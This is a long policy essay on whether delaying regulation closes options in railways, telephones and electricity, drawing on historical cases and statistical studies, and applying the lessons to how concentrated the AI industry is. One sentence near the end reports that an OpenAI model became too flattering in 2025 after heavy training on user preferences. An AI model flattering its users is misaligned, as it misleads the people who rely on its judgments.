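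By 1938 the share of spare generating plant had fallen from 80 percent to about 15 percent, and generation costs had fallen by 24 percent, according to *Principles for the formulation of policy for the Electricity System*, a paper from the Scottish engineering institution IESIS. The savings from building fewer power stations equalled three-quarters of the cost of the grid. Some of the fall in generation costs would have come anyway as turbines improved. Coleman (2019) argues in *Security of Supply* that governments wanted a network that could survive bombing and sabotage more than they wanted efficiency.

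The delay had made reform harder, since hundreds of owners had to agree to it or be forced to accept it. It had also let British engineers see how American and German networks worked before building their own. But the 1926 Act did not change local distribution, which remained split among 562 companies and councils. Many of the companies expected to lose their profitable urban areas when their 42-year terms ended, so they had little reason to connect with municipal networks. The power to buy them out still hindered cooperation long after it had stopped deterring investors. The Labour government ended the problem in 1948 by nationalising the whole industry.

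### Changing frequency

A national grid also needed one frequency. Most of Britain used 50 cycles a second, but the Clyde Valley, north-east England, central England and part of South Wales had areas that used 25 or 40. The north-east, with Newcastle's admired regional system, was an early leader but still had to change frequency. Engineers rewound generators and installed more than 1.5 million horsepower of new motors on customers' premises.

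Ministers estimated the cost of changing frequency at £19 million, or £16.3 million after offsetting savings and receipts (Hansard (1932)). The Board eventually spent about £16 million, according to Electrical Times (1944), which recalled that some suppliers had at first objected vigorously. That was more than half the cost of building the grid. The Board paid for the work and recovered the money through a levy on every supplier in the country. One MP complained in 1929, correctly, that consumers would pay in the end (Hansard (1929)). But the levy settled how to divide the cost, the question that had kept the Australian colonies from agreeing on a railway gauge for decades.

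Japan never adopted a single frequency for its electricity. In the 1890s Tokyo's electricity company bought German generators that ran at 50 hertz (cycles per second), and Osaka's bought American ones that ran at 60. Later power stations and factories in each region matched the frequency already in use. The border between the two systems still runs across the middle of the main island, and power can cross it only through converter stations.

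The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 knocked out the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and many other power stations in the east. Tokyo's power company expected to supply about 31 gigawatts against demand of about 41. The converters could carry only 1 gigawatt from the west, a tenth of the gap. The company cut power to districts in turn for two weeks, and that summer the government ordered large users in the east to reduce their peak demand by 15 percent. A single frequency would have helped but might not have closed the gap, because the western companies had limited spare capacity and the lines between regions were weak.

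In 2012 the Japanese government estimated that moving to one frequency would cost the power companies about 10 trillion yen, not counting changes to customers' equipment. Japan chose to build more converters instead. Their capacity had reached 2.1 gigawatts by 2021, with a target of 3 gigawatts later in the decade. The old frequencies are locked in, but converters give Japan much of the benefit of a common frequency for a small part of the cost of switching, so the choice made in the 1890s now matters less than that cost suggests.

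### Why Insull asked for regulation

Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electricity company, told a meeting of electricity executives in June 1898 that their industry needed public control. "Acute competition necessarily frightens the investor," he said, and forces companies to pay more for capital (Public Utilities Fortnightly's *1898's Historic Speech*). He proposed that one company in each area should have the exclusive right to serve it, and that the state should in return limit the company's prices to its costs plus a fair profit.

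Interest was one of a power company's largest expenses. A company that has invested four dollars for every dollar of annual sales can cut prices by about 4 percent if its cost of capital falls by one percentage point. According to MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, Insull preferred state regulation to local politics and to city ownership, which many reformers then favoured. Most other executives opposed him at first.

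*Samuel Insull and the Movement for State Utility Regulatory Commissions* (McDonald 1958) presents Insull as a realist who accepted that a natural monopoly needs public supervision. The state regulation he proposed also served his own interests, since a commission would protect his company from competitors and city councils. A committee that included Insull and the economist John Commons did some of the preparatory work, and Commons then drafted Wisconsin's law (Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Our Industry's Declaration of Independence*). Wisconsin and New York set up the first strong commissions in 1907, and most other states followed within about a decade.

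This regulation came early, while the industry was still consolidating, and it lasted in good part because the companies it regulated supported it. It also made public ownership less likely, as Insull had intended.

### Breaking up the holding companies

The state commissions regulated the companies that ran power stations and wires. During the 1910s and 1920s, investors bought control of these companies through holding companies, which exist mainly to own shares in other firms. A holding company in New York could charge its subsidiaries in twenty states for engineering, management and loans, and each state commission saw only the charges in its own state. In 1927 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not regulate the price of power sold across its border. The commissions kept their legal powers while the industry moved out of their reach, a process gradualists call drift.

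Holding companies could also own other holding companies. Suppose an operating company has $100 million of assets, and voting shares account for a quarter of its funding. Half of those shares, worth $12.5 million, give control. If a holding company owns only those shares and is itself a quarter funded by voting shares, controlling it takes about $1.6 million. Adding another holding company on the same terms reduces that to about $200,000. The groups did bring small utilities cheaper finance and skilled engineers, but small losses at the operating companies could wipe out the holding companies above them.

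By 1932 eight holding companies controlled three-quarters of private electricity generation, according to Works in Progress. Insull's group apparently controlled about an eighth of the country's electricity (PBS). The group collapsed that spring, and many small investors lost their savings. Insull fled to Europe and later stood trial, and juries acquitted him.

Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act in August 1935. It required holding companies to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the new federal stock market regulator. A provision that the companies called the "death sentence" would have the commission limit each group to a single connected system, with narrow exceptions, and remove surplus layers of ownership. The measure nearly failed. The Senate kept the provision by one vote in June, and the House rejected it by 216 to 146 in July after an enormous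 lobbying campaign by the companies. The final version was a compromise.

Most large groups refused to register until the Supreme Court upheld the registration requirement in 1938, and the Court did not uphold the break-up provisions until 1946. The Energy Information Administration counted 216 registered holding companies in 1938 and 18 in 1958. Most former subsidiaries became independent or joined compact regional groups. The government broke up an industry that had already concentrated, and did so on a larger scale than in the break-up of AT&T.

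Several conditions made it possible to break up the utility holding companies. The Depression and Insull's collapse had discredited them, and Roosevelt's party had large majorities in Congress. The Federal Trade Commission had been investigating the groups since 1928 and had documented inflated asset values and excessive fees, so legislators had evidence ready when public anger peaked. Separating the groups was also fairly simple in practice because each operating company already had its own plant, staff and customers. The Securities and Exchange Commission could divide the shares without changing the physical network. Shareholders often received stock in the separated companies, and rising share prices in the 1940s made the process less painful. A firm whose parts depend on one another every hour would be harder to divide.

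### Reliability rules

On 9 November 1965 a failure on a line in Ontario cut off power to about 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. The industry responded in 1968 by forming a council, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which wrote operating rules that companies followed voluntarily. This worked fairly well while utilities were local monopolies that helped one another. In the 1990s Congress and federal regulators opened wholesale electricity to competition, and a company that spent money on spare capacity could then lose business to one that did not.

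Two large blackouts in the western states in 1996 led NERC and a federal advisory panel to recommend binding rules. The Senate passed a bill in 2000, but the House did not. Later versions became part of a wider energy bill and stalled in disputes about other parts of it.

On 14 August 2003 power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees while a software fault silenced the local company's alarms. The failure spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. American and Canadian investigators found that operators had broken several of the voluntary rules. Their first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory. Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, the same law that repealed the 1935 Holding Company Act. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission put NERC in charge of enforcement, and 83 standards became binding in June 2007. Companies could be fined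 up to $1 million a day for each violation. In 2009 a Florida utility agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

Nearly forty years of voluntary rules had not closed the option of mandatory ones, and had made the change easier because the standards, the experts and the organisation already existed. But the proposal was ready by the late 1990s, and the delay after that brought little new knowledge. Binding rules might not have prevented the 2003 blackout, but they would have given the Ohio company a reason to trim its trees.

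### Light-water reactors

Nuclear power is a well-known case of suspected technical lock-in. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water both to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Other designs use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or graphite with gas cooling. The economist Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990) that light-water reactors became dominant because of an early military decision and may not have been the best design for power stations.

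In the early 1950s the US Navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines, which needed compact reactors. American officials then wanted a civilian plant quickly, to show leadership in peaceful uses of atomic energy, and adapted a naval design for the plant that opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. American support helped spread the technology to Europe. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold plants at fixed prices and took losses to build orders. Builders and operators learned from each new plant how to improve the next, which is the kind of increasing returns that Arthur described. By the time rival designs were ready for the market, light water had a long lead. Even France, which had developed its own gas-cooled reactors, switched in 1969.

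The claim that light water is inferior is the weakest part of the case. Cowan drew on engineering and cost comparisons, but few companies had built the alternative designs, and nobody knows how they would have performed with equal investment. Britain tested one alternative, the gas-cooled reactor, at scale, but its Dungeness B station, ordered in 1965, first supplied power only in 1983. Britain chose light water for its next new type of station, at Sizewell. In the United States, a gas-cooled plant at Fort St. Vrain in Colorado ran poorly and closed in 1989. Canada, however, built a successful industry on heavy water, and India also adopted the design, so a government willing to pay for an alternative could still have one.

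Liebowitz and Margolis's objection to lock-in applies here too. If another reactor design had been clearly better, its owner could have subsidised the first buyers, as General Electric and Westinghouse did. General Atomic, an American company, won orders for large gas-cooled reactors in the early 1970s, but all fell through. Reactors are harder to launch this way than video recorders, however, because each one is very expensive and takes years to show how well it works. The developer must also satisfy safety regulators whose rules and expertise developed around light-water reactors.

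## Statistical studies and a comparison of the three industries

The railway, telephone and electricity histories show that governments sometimes reformed industries long after a few firms had come to dominate them. They can't show how often large firms use their size to block reform, or how much good late reform does. Economists and political scientists have studied parts of both questions statistically. No study measures the chance that a governance option survives while an industry concentrates, so each one tests a single step in the argument for acting early.

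### Whether size buys influence

People who expect options to close usually argue that bigger firms can buy more political influence. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024) tested this in *Political Power and Market Power* by following the lobbying of American companies before and after mergers. Their sample covers about 15,000 firms with public accounts, in half-year periods from 1999 to 2017. They combined the lobbying of firms that would eventually merge from the start, so a merger could not raise the total just by joining two budgets.

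After the average merger, the combined firm spent $70,000 to $180,000 more on lobbying per half-year, an increase of about 15 to 35 percent. The increase was larger when the merging companies were big or in the same industry. Only 8 percent of firms lobbied at the start of the study period, and a merger raised the chance that a firm would set up its first in-house lobbying team by 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points. Firms that set one up lobbied in 87 percent of the remaining periods.

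Cowgill and colleagues explain the increase with a model in which two firms sell the same product and pay a regulator to favour them, for example by keeping out imports. A merged firm lobbies more because it keeps all the profit from a favourable rule, part of which two rivals would compete away. If A is the size of the market and w is the weight the regulator gives to the harm done, the two firms together obtain favours worth 4(A − 1) ÷ (9w − 4), and a merged firm obtains (A − 1) ÷ (2w − 1). With w at 2, a merger increases the favour by a sixth and the spending on it by 36 percent, since lobbying costs are proportional to the square of the favour. A merger can instead reduce lobbying if the firms want opposite rules, because they stop lobbying against each other.

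Firms choose when to merge, and something that makes a merger attractive, such as a coming change in the law, could also make lobbying more worthwhile. To reduce this problem, Cowgill and colleagues also used waves of mergers across the whole economy, which affected some firms more than others for reasons outside their control. They found little sign that firms had increased their lobbying before merging. Equitable Growth (2023), an American research organisation, called the evidence in an earlier draft of their paper intriguing but preliminary.

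McCarty and Shahshahani (2023), in *Testing Political Antitrust*, used nearly a million federal lobbying records for the same years and reached a different conclusion. They found no positive relationship between the top few firms' share of an industry's sales and their share of its lobbying, and in some versions of the test the relationship was significantly negative. On average, only 39 of the 100 companies with the highest revenue were also among the 100 biggest spenders on lobbying. Lobbying rose with revenue, but less than proportionally, so companies with higher revenue tended to spend less on lobbying per dollar of sales.

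The two results are partly compatible. Cowgill and colleagues found that lobbying by the whole industry and its trade associations also rose with mergers, so total spending can grow without the largest firms taking a bigger share of it. But they also found that a merged firm spends more than the two separate firms did, whereas if larger firms spend less per dollar of sales, that would suggest it should spend less. Their before-and-after comparison is better evidence of what a merger does. McCarty and Shahshahani's result is better evidence on whether smaller competitors are still heard in concentrated industries, and it suggests that they are. McCarty and Shahshahani caution that firms also have other ways to gain influence, such as hiring former officials or warning that a rule will cost jobs.

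Lobbying may also make firms bigger. In *The Effects of Firms' Lobbying on Resource Misallocation*, Huneeus and Kim (2018) studied all publicly traded American firms from 1999, about 12 percent of which lobbied in a typical year. Successful firms have more money to spend on lobbying, so simply comparing firms would not show whether lobbying made them bigger. Huneeus and Kim therefore looked at cases where a politician whose district lay near a firm's headquarters joined a committee that handled bills the firm cared about. This made the firm's lobbying more valuable for a reason outside its control. They estimated that 10 percent more lobbying led to 3 percent more revenue.

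That estimate is about ten times as large as the one from a simple comparison, which may mean that the method corrected a serious bias or that it introduced one. Huneeus and Kim's estimates for the whole economy also changed a great deal between drafts. In 2018 they calculated that lobbying lowered American productivity by 22 percent, but in *The Effects of Firms' Lobbying on Resource Misallocation* (2021) they estimated that eliminating lobbying would raise productivity by 6 percent. Choi (2021), in *Lobbying, Trade, and Misallocation*, finds that lobbying can raise productivity if the most productive firms use it to escape burdens that held them back.

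Together these studies allow a rough test of the fear that economic and political power reinforce each other without limit. If a merger raises lobbying by 15 to 35 percent, and each 10 percent increase in lobbying brings 3 percent more revenue, the merged firm's revenue grows by about 4 to 9 percent. The extra revenue then pays for more lobbying, but since lobbying grows less than proportionally with revenue, each round adds less than a third of the one before. In total, revenue rises by at most about 6 to 14 percent. This resembles the urn with weak feedback, in which an early leader stays ahead but doesn't take over everything. The calculation combines estimates from different samples and covers only lobbying, so it indicates only the rough scale of the effect.

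Large firms also sometimes lobby for regulation that serves their interests, as Samuel Insull did when he campaigned for state control of electricity prices. A rule that imposes the same fixed cost on every firm costs a large company less per sale, so the company may support the rule because it drives out smaller rivals. More lobbying may therefore change which rules pass more than whether any do.

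### Electricity prices and a coding error

About a third of American states still had no state regulation of electricity in 1920, so economists could compare them with the states that had regulated early. In 1962 George Stigler and Claire Friedland compared prices across states in the early 1920s, allowing for differences in income, urbanisation, fuel prices and access to hydroelectric power. They found that prices in regulated states were less than 5 percent lower, and the difference was statistically weak. Economists had generally assumed that utility regulation worked, and the finding helped to change their minds.

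The finding understated the size of the effect. Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's, explained the error in an essay republished by Chicago Booth Review (1993). Stigler and Friedland had marked regulated states with a 10 instead of a 1, and had used base-10 logarithms but read the results as if they were natural ones. For example, a coefficient of −0.0125 would look like a price cut of about 1 percent, but with their coding it meant multiplying the price by 10 to the power of −0.125, or 0.75, which is a cut of 25 percent. When Peltzman repeated the calculation on the original data, he found that regulation lowered prices by about a quarter and raised output by more than half.

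The corrected effect is still statistically weak, so the data are compatible with either a large benefit or none. States also did not adopt regulation at random. A state with an unusually strong reform movement or cooperative power company might have had lower prices anyway. The study can't show that early regulation worked, but it no longer supports the claim that early regulation did nothing.

Peltzman also describes a 1972 survey by the economist Jordan, who concluded that the effect of regulation depended on the industry's structure beforehand. In Jordan's view, regulating existing monopolies such as electricity made little difference, while regulating industries that would otherwise have been competitive, mainly in transport, raised prices and protected the companies. The conclusion about monopolies looks weaker after the correction to the electricity figures. The conclusion about competitive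 industries is a reason for caution about acting early, since a government that regulates an industry before it has concentrated may help to create the monopoly it fears.

### What late remedies achieved

A government may be able to adopt a measure decades late but find that it no longer does much good. The two big American cases against AT&T allow a test of this. The 1956 settlement made the company license all its existing patents royalty-free. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on closely matched patents owned by others. They found that the settlement led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. In a 2017 draft with the same title, they estimated the increase in follow-on inventions at 17 percent and attributed it mainly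 to young and small companies.

Telecommunications probably did not share in the gain because companies there had little use for a free patent if they had no one to sell to. Bell's local companies bought most of their equipment from Bell's own manufacturer, Western Electric, and could refuse to connect equipment made by others. The settlement therefore did the most good in markets outside the scope of the lawsuit.

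The 1984 break-up dealt with that obstacle directly. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares patenting by American inventors in 232 narrow fields where Bell had been active before the lawsuit with patenting in 6,144 similar fields where it had not. Patenting in the two groups followed similar trends through the 1970s. After the government and AT&T announced the break-up in 1982, patenting in Bell's fields rose by 19 percent relative to the others, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 31 percent, or about 1,065 extra patents a year. Between 1982 and 1986, the share of equipment that Bell's local companies bought from Western Electric fell from 92 to 58 percent.

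Many people had feared that the break-up would harm Bell Laboratories, one of the most productive research centres in history. Watzinger and Schnitzer used the records of IBM, Kodak and General Electric to estimate what Bell would have done without the break-up. Compared with this estimate, Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year, a drop of 24 percent, but about 16 more heavily cited patents. Other companies more than made up for the drop.

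They also ran the same kind of test on the 1911 break-up of Standard Oil, after which patenting in oil-related fields rose by about 15 percent.

Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, and telecommunications was changing quickly in the 1980s for other reasons, including digital switching and cheaper computers. Comparing closely related fields reduces that second problem but can't remove it. IBM is also an awkward stand-in for Bell, because the government dropped its own case to break up IBM on the day it announced the Bell settlement. Still, the best available estimate is that a structural remedy worked even though it came more than sixty years after Bell became dominant. Watzinger and Schnitzer infer that the country had missed out on inventions in the meantime. If they are right, waiting did not close the option, but it harmed customers every year.

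### How long a narrow decision lasts

A policy window matters most if the decisions made in it last. The closest measure of how long they last comes from the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, who collected more than 800 policies that had passed or failed by no more than 2.5 percentage points in American state referendums since 1900. The outcome of a vote that close is nearly random, so the policies that barely passed should resemble those that barely failed, and later differences between them should reflect the vote itself.

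A century after the vote, just under 80 percent of the policies that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that had barely failed. Many of the failed measures passed within a few years or decades, but few did after that. The gap was above 40 percentage points after 20, 40 and 100 years. A narrow win therefore added, on average, at least 40 years to the time a policy was in force over the century. Charities that fund policy campaigns have often assumed a gain of about five years.

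A smaller study shows how places that narrowly reject a measure can later catch up. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, examined 1,640 local votes on paying to preserve open land, held by 1,031 American municipalities between 1988 and 2012. Places where the first vote narrowly failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums than places where it narrowly passed, and passed about 0.28 more. Second attempts succeeded about half the time. Gill and colleagues conclude that voters often reverse an initial defeat, but by their own figures the later votes made up only a little over a quarter of the original difference. Close elections for office can also have lasting effects. In research summarised by LSE (2015), American legislators who barely won their seats tended to keep winning, and went on voting the same way even when their districts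 disagreed.

In the hypothetical safety rule discussed earlier, a government did better to wait if the option to adopt the rule later had more than a 47 percent chance of surviving. Only 40 percent of narrowly failed referendums later became law. The figures are not directly comparable, because postponing a measure is different from losing a vote on it, and many of the failed measures took decades to pass. Still, the comparison suggests that the chance of losing a measure for good is far from negligible. Bad measures that passed also lasted, so a mistake made in a policy window may persist as long as a success.

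Freitas-Groff says the results persist because people stop paying attention once the vote is over. He found little sign that policies change people's minds or create their own supporters. In Pierson's account, by contrast, the beneficiaries of a rule organise to defend it. Freitas-Groff's explanation suggests that closed decisions may be easier to reopen, because the obstacle is neglect rather than organised opposition. Persistence was weaker for issues that attracted more interest.

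These results are limited evidence about AI laws. American states hold referendums on single yes-or-no questions, while legislatures bargain. Freitas-Groff found that failed bills in Congress often passed later in a weaker form. He had too few cases on any one subject to tell whether the results differ for fast-moving technologies. The results also cover only measures that reached a close vote, which most proposals never do.

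### The cases side by side

The table below lists twenty measures from the three industries. "Dominance" is roughly the date by which a few firms or a cartel controlled most of the market. A measure "stayed open" if a government could still have adopted it at a cost not much higher than before, and "became dearer" if the system's growth added heavily to that cost.

| Measure | Dominance | Intervention | Trigger | What happened to the option |
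|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public purchase** | | | | |
| British railways | 1921, by a merger law | 1948 | Two wars, a Labour majority | Stayed open |
| Prussian railways | Several large companies | From 1879 | Bismarck wanted income and control of rates | Stayed open |
| British telegraph | 1865 | 1870 | Merchants and newspapers | Became dearer |
| American telegraph | 1866 | Never; right created 1866 | None | Stayed open in law |
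| British telephone | 1889 | 1912 | The company's licence expired | Stayed open |
| American telephone | 1921 | 1918–19 | First World War | Closed after one bad year |
| **Price and access rules** | | | | |
| American railway rates | By 1906 | 1887 and 1906 | Anger among shippers | Closed 1897, reopened 1906 |
| American long-distance competition | 1921 | 1969–77 | Microwave radio, a determined entrant | Closed for decades, then reopened |
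| American electricity prices | Still consolidating | From 1907 | Insull and reformers | Stayed open |
| **Structural remedies** | | | | |
| Northern Securities railways | About 1901 | 1904 | Mergers, higher rates | Stayed open |
| American utility holding companies | By 1932 | From 1935 | Depression, Insull's collapse | Stayed open |
| Bell telephone system | 1921 | 1984 | Complaints from competitors | Stayed open |
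| **Technical standards** | | | | |
| British track gauge | None | 1846, finished 1892 | Trains meeting at Gloucester | Stayed open |
| Southern American gauge | Cartel from 1875 | 1886 | Trade with the North | Stayed open |
| Australian gauge | None | 1957–82 | Traffic between states | Became dearer |
| British frequency | None | From 1926 | The national grid | Became dearer |
| Japanese frequency | Regional companies | Never | Reviewed after 2011 | Closed; converters instead |
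| **Safety rules** | | | | |
| British brakes and signals | Regional companies | 1889 | Armagh disaster | Stayed open |
| American couplers and brakes | None | 1893 | Deaths of railway workers | Stayed open |
| American grid reliability | Regional monopolies | 2005 | 2003 blackout | Stayed open |

Thirteen of the options stayed open, three became harder to adopt, and four closed, though two of those four later reopened. Whether an option stayed open depended more on the type of measure than on the industry. The option of adopting safety rules never closed, nor did any structural remedy, although Bell's took two lawsuits and 63 years. Technical standards were the most likely to become harder to adopt. Public purchase depended almost entirely on whether a government wanted it.

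Most of the late interventions followed an event that angered or frightened the public, such as a disaster, a financial collapse or a jump in prices. One would expect this from Freitas-Groff's account of fading attention. Expert advice was rarely enough by itself, and recommendations on railway brakes and grid reliability went unheeded for years.

### What closed the options

The argument about AI depends on concentration to explain why options close, and the table gives that explanation limited support. Only one of the four closures, the loss of competition in long-distance telephone service, clearly followed dominance by one firm. Even that closure was partly due to the cost of building a second network before microwave radio. Concentration also prompted reforms, in which Congress restored its control of railway rates and broke up the utility holding companies.

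The growth of the installed base explains the technical standards better. Track and motors became more expensive to convert each year, whoever owned them. How ownership was divided often determined whether anyone would pay, as the Australian colonies' dispute over the cost showed.

Court rulings, such as the railway rate decisions of 1897 and the 1927 decision on power sales across state lines, closed options faster than either. The railway cases showed that how long the options stay closed depends on whether Congress can overrule the court. An industry's size matters little here, except that large companies can afford to keep suing.

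Settlements that the industry wanted are harder to judge, because they closed options without forbidding anything. The Kingsbury Commitment and Insull's state commissions both offered the public real benefits, but they also made stronger measures look unnecessary. A government that accepts an early compromise may give up a later option, which is an argument against taking the first deal offered and against assuming that any early rule is better than none.

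The public takeover of the American telephone system in 1918 fits none of these explanations, because poor government management discredited the idea. This badly prepared attempt closed the option more thoroughly than a long delay did in most of the other cases.

### The limits of twenty cases

These cases are too few and too similar to support precise conclusions. Even if the twenty cases were independent random draws, four closures would be compatible with a true rate from about 6 to 44 percent. They are neither random nor independent, since seventeen are American or British and several share the same laws, courts and politicians. The American holding-company law and the Bell break-up, for example, both drew on a tradition of breaking up large firms that other countries largely lacked.

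Historians also choose cases with memorable outcomes. A successful break-up gets books and statistical studies, while a remedy that officials quietly decided not to attempt leaves little trace. This probably makes late reform look easier than it was. Some attempts failed, such as the abandoned case against IBM, and there must be proposals that nobody wrote down because everyone knew they would fail. Selection can also make late reform look harder than it was, since people who write about missed chances look for moments when options seemed to close.

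Later governments learned from earlier ones. Canada's law on track gauge, for example, was a response to Britain's troubles, and Parliament wrote the price formula for the telephone purchase after overpaying for the telegraph. The first case in each pair partly explains why the second went differently, so the two aren't independent tests of the effects of acting early or late.

The dates also depend on hindsight. Nobody in 1907 knew that Bell would dominate for most of the century, and we can call 1921 the year of dominance only because we know what came next. Several of the dates could reasonably shift by a decade. A measure that "stayed open" may have looked hopeless at the time, as breaking up AT&T did to many people in 1956.

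All three industries also relied on tracks, wires and power stations that could not be moved abroad. A government could wait thirty years and the assets would still be there, which may be the main reason so many of the options stayed open.

### Fewer firms to watch

Some people argue instead that concentration makes regulation easier. An inspector can visit five companies but not five thousand. Large firms have staff who can carry out complicated rules, and they have reputations and property to lose. When there are only a few firms, they can also agree on a common standard quickly, as the southern American railways did in 1886.

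The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of regulating a product through its few producers. The treaty phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Thousands of businesses used CFCs, but only a few chemical companies made them. Five made them in the United States, and one of these, DuPont, supplied about a quarter of the world market. The American government could limit the total supply by giving each producer and importer a quota, without inspecting every refrigerator factory. Governments agreed to halve consumption by the end of the 1990s, then tightened the terms, and rich countries ended almost all production by 1996.

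The treaty succeeded for other reasons besides the small number of producers. CFCs were a minor part of DuPont's business, and the company expected to sell the substitutes. American producers also preferred a treaty to a national law because a treaty would bind their European competitors too. A concentrated industry that depended on CFCs for most of its profits might have coordinated just as easily to fight the treaty, and the merger studies suggest that it would have had more to spend on the fight.

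A regulator that deals with a few firms also depends on them for information. The American state commissions supervised only a handful of power companies, yet the holding companies still escaped their control.

The strongest test of the argument came after the CFC producers had closed their plants. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising again for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, where investigators had found small foam factories still using CFC-11. The Chinese authorities had to find and shut down scattered illegal producers and users, and emissions then fell.

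## How the AI industry resembles and differs from the older networks

Like a railway or a power company, an AI developer spends heavily before it sells anything and can then serve each extra customer cheaply. That resemblance is the main reason to expect AI to concentrate as the older networks did. But the AI industry consists of several layers of businesses, and some layers have far fewer sellers than others.

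### Concentration by layer

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. When they wrote, a question typed into ChatGPT passed through all four. The ChatGPT application used an OpenAI model, which ran in Microsoft's cloud on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured.

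| Layer | Leading firms | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, with 80 to 95 percent of AI graphics chips in 2023 | Google makes its own chips; AMD and Intel are trying to catch up |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC, which relies on printing machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes | Samsung is the only other maker of comparably small chips |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Little at the same scale |
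| Frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Open-weight models a few months behind |
| Applications | Many firms | New products appear constantly |

At the model layer, a few systems lead, but others are close behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the four highest-scoring models on a widely used index were closed, meaning customers could use them only through the developer, and the next four were open.

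Some firms also operate in several layers. Google designs chips, rents out computers, trains models and sells applications. The paper *Antitrust & AI supply chains* examines the risk that such firms will extend their power from one layer to the next, and several factors that might prevent it.

### The natural monopoly test

Economists test for a natural monopoly by comparing costs. If C is the cost of producing a given quantity, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the amounts that two firms would each supply, one firm must be able to produce the total for less:

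C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

In the simplest case, an AI company pays a fixed sum F to train a model and c for each answer. One firm that gives Q answers spends F + cQ. Two firms that split the customers spend 2F + cQ in total, because each has to train its own model. The single firm is cheaper by F, so AI passes the test for a natural monopoly. Narechania argued this in a 2022 article and described a second force that favors a single firm. The developer of a popular model collects more data from users and uses it to improve the model, which attracts more users.

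Almost any software passes the test in this form, so the size of F matters more. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib 2026) estimates that training a leading model costs up to $1 billion and answering ChatGPT's users costs perhaps $5 billion. On those figures, one firm could serve the market for $6 billion, and two firms together could serve it for $7 billion, only 17 percent more. OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025 was over $13 billion, enough to support several competitors.

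Their training figure leaves out research, although they say elsewhere that developers put all their profits and hundreds of billions of dollars from investors into research and development. A company that must do this research to compete has a much larger fixed cost. With a hypothetical research budget of $10 billion per firm, one firm would spend $16 billion and two would spend $27 billion, or 69 percent more. Whether AI is a natural monopoly in practice therefore depends on whether competitors must do this research themselves or can cheaply follow the leaders.

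### The case against waiting

Narechania and Sitaraman argue that AI does not change too fast to regulate. In their view, the technology changes quickly but the structure of the industry does not, because chips and cloud computing remain expensive to provide. Harms such as high prices, or a cloud company favouring its own applications, follow from that structure and are already foreseeable.

In their view, waiting gives firms time to entrench themselves in the economy and in politics. Firms merge and customers find it hard to switch, until regulators cannot effectively undo the consolidation. A mature industry can also use its wealth to delay, weaken or block rules. They read the Collingridge dilemma as a warning that regulation postponed for lack of information may never come. Zuckerman's *AI's railroad to corruption* raises a similar fear, that the power of the largest AI companies will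 revive the corrupt politics of America's Gilded Age in the late nineteenth century.

Narechania and Sitaraman do not expect antitrust lawsuits to be enough. Courts take cases one at a time, often years after the conduct, and the Supreme Court has made several kinds of case hard to win. For example, someone who accuses a company of selling below cost to destroy a competitor must also show that the company was likely to recover its losses later. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer to set rules in advance, such as equal terms for all customers and compatibility between competing services, and to create publicly owned cloud computing. They would not adopt every rule at once. Nobody yet knows whether combining chips and cloud computing brings benefits, so they would let companies own both for now but require fair access.

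The history of the older networks partly supports this case, since political entrenchment often slowed reform but rarely made it impossible.

### The case for doing nothing yet

Goldstein and Salib limit their argument to general-purpose models and grant that chips and cloud computing look more concentrated. In the market for models, they expect fast followers to keep prices down. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months, so matching a billion-dollar model two years later would cost about $125 million. Capability also rises slowly with computing power, so a model nearly as good as the best needs far less computing power to train.

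Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023, and in late 2024 DeepSeek reported training a stronger one for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure excluded the cost of earlier research. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure did too, and that others can now build such a model without repeating the research. They compare this to a nineteenth century in which the cost of laying track halved every eight months. Within a few years, a rival could then have built a second railway beside the first at little extra cost and competed on price.

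Goldstein and Salib also doubt that user data gives the leaders a lasting advantage. Developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. This requires engineers who can design good problems, not large numbers of users. Training too heavily on what users like can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when one of its models became too flattering. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) also concludes that the right kind of data matters more than large amounts of user data. Goldstein and Salib concede that user data could become important again if models have to learn physical trades by watching and directing people.

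Finally, AI products differ from one another, so one company is unlikely to serve everyone. Someone may prefer Claude for writing code and ChatGPT for mathematics, and pay for both.

One argument is that even if AI did become a natural monopoly, the best response might be "nothing, at least for now". It draws on the Nobel Prize-winning work of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, which found that innovation is greatest when firms face competition but can still profit from being ahead. If a government licensed one AI company and set its prices and quality, officials would have to decide which research was promising, and even leading experts disagree about that.

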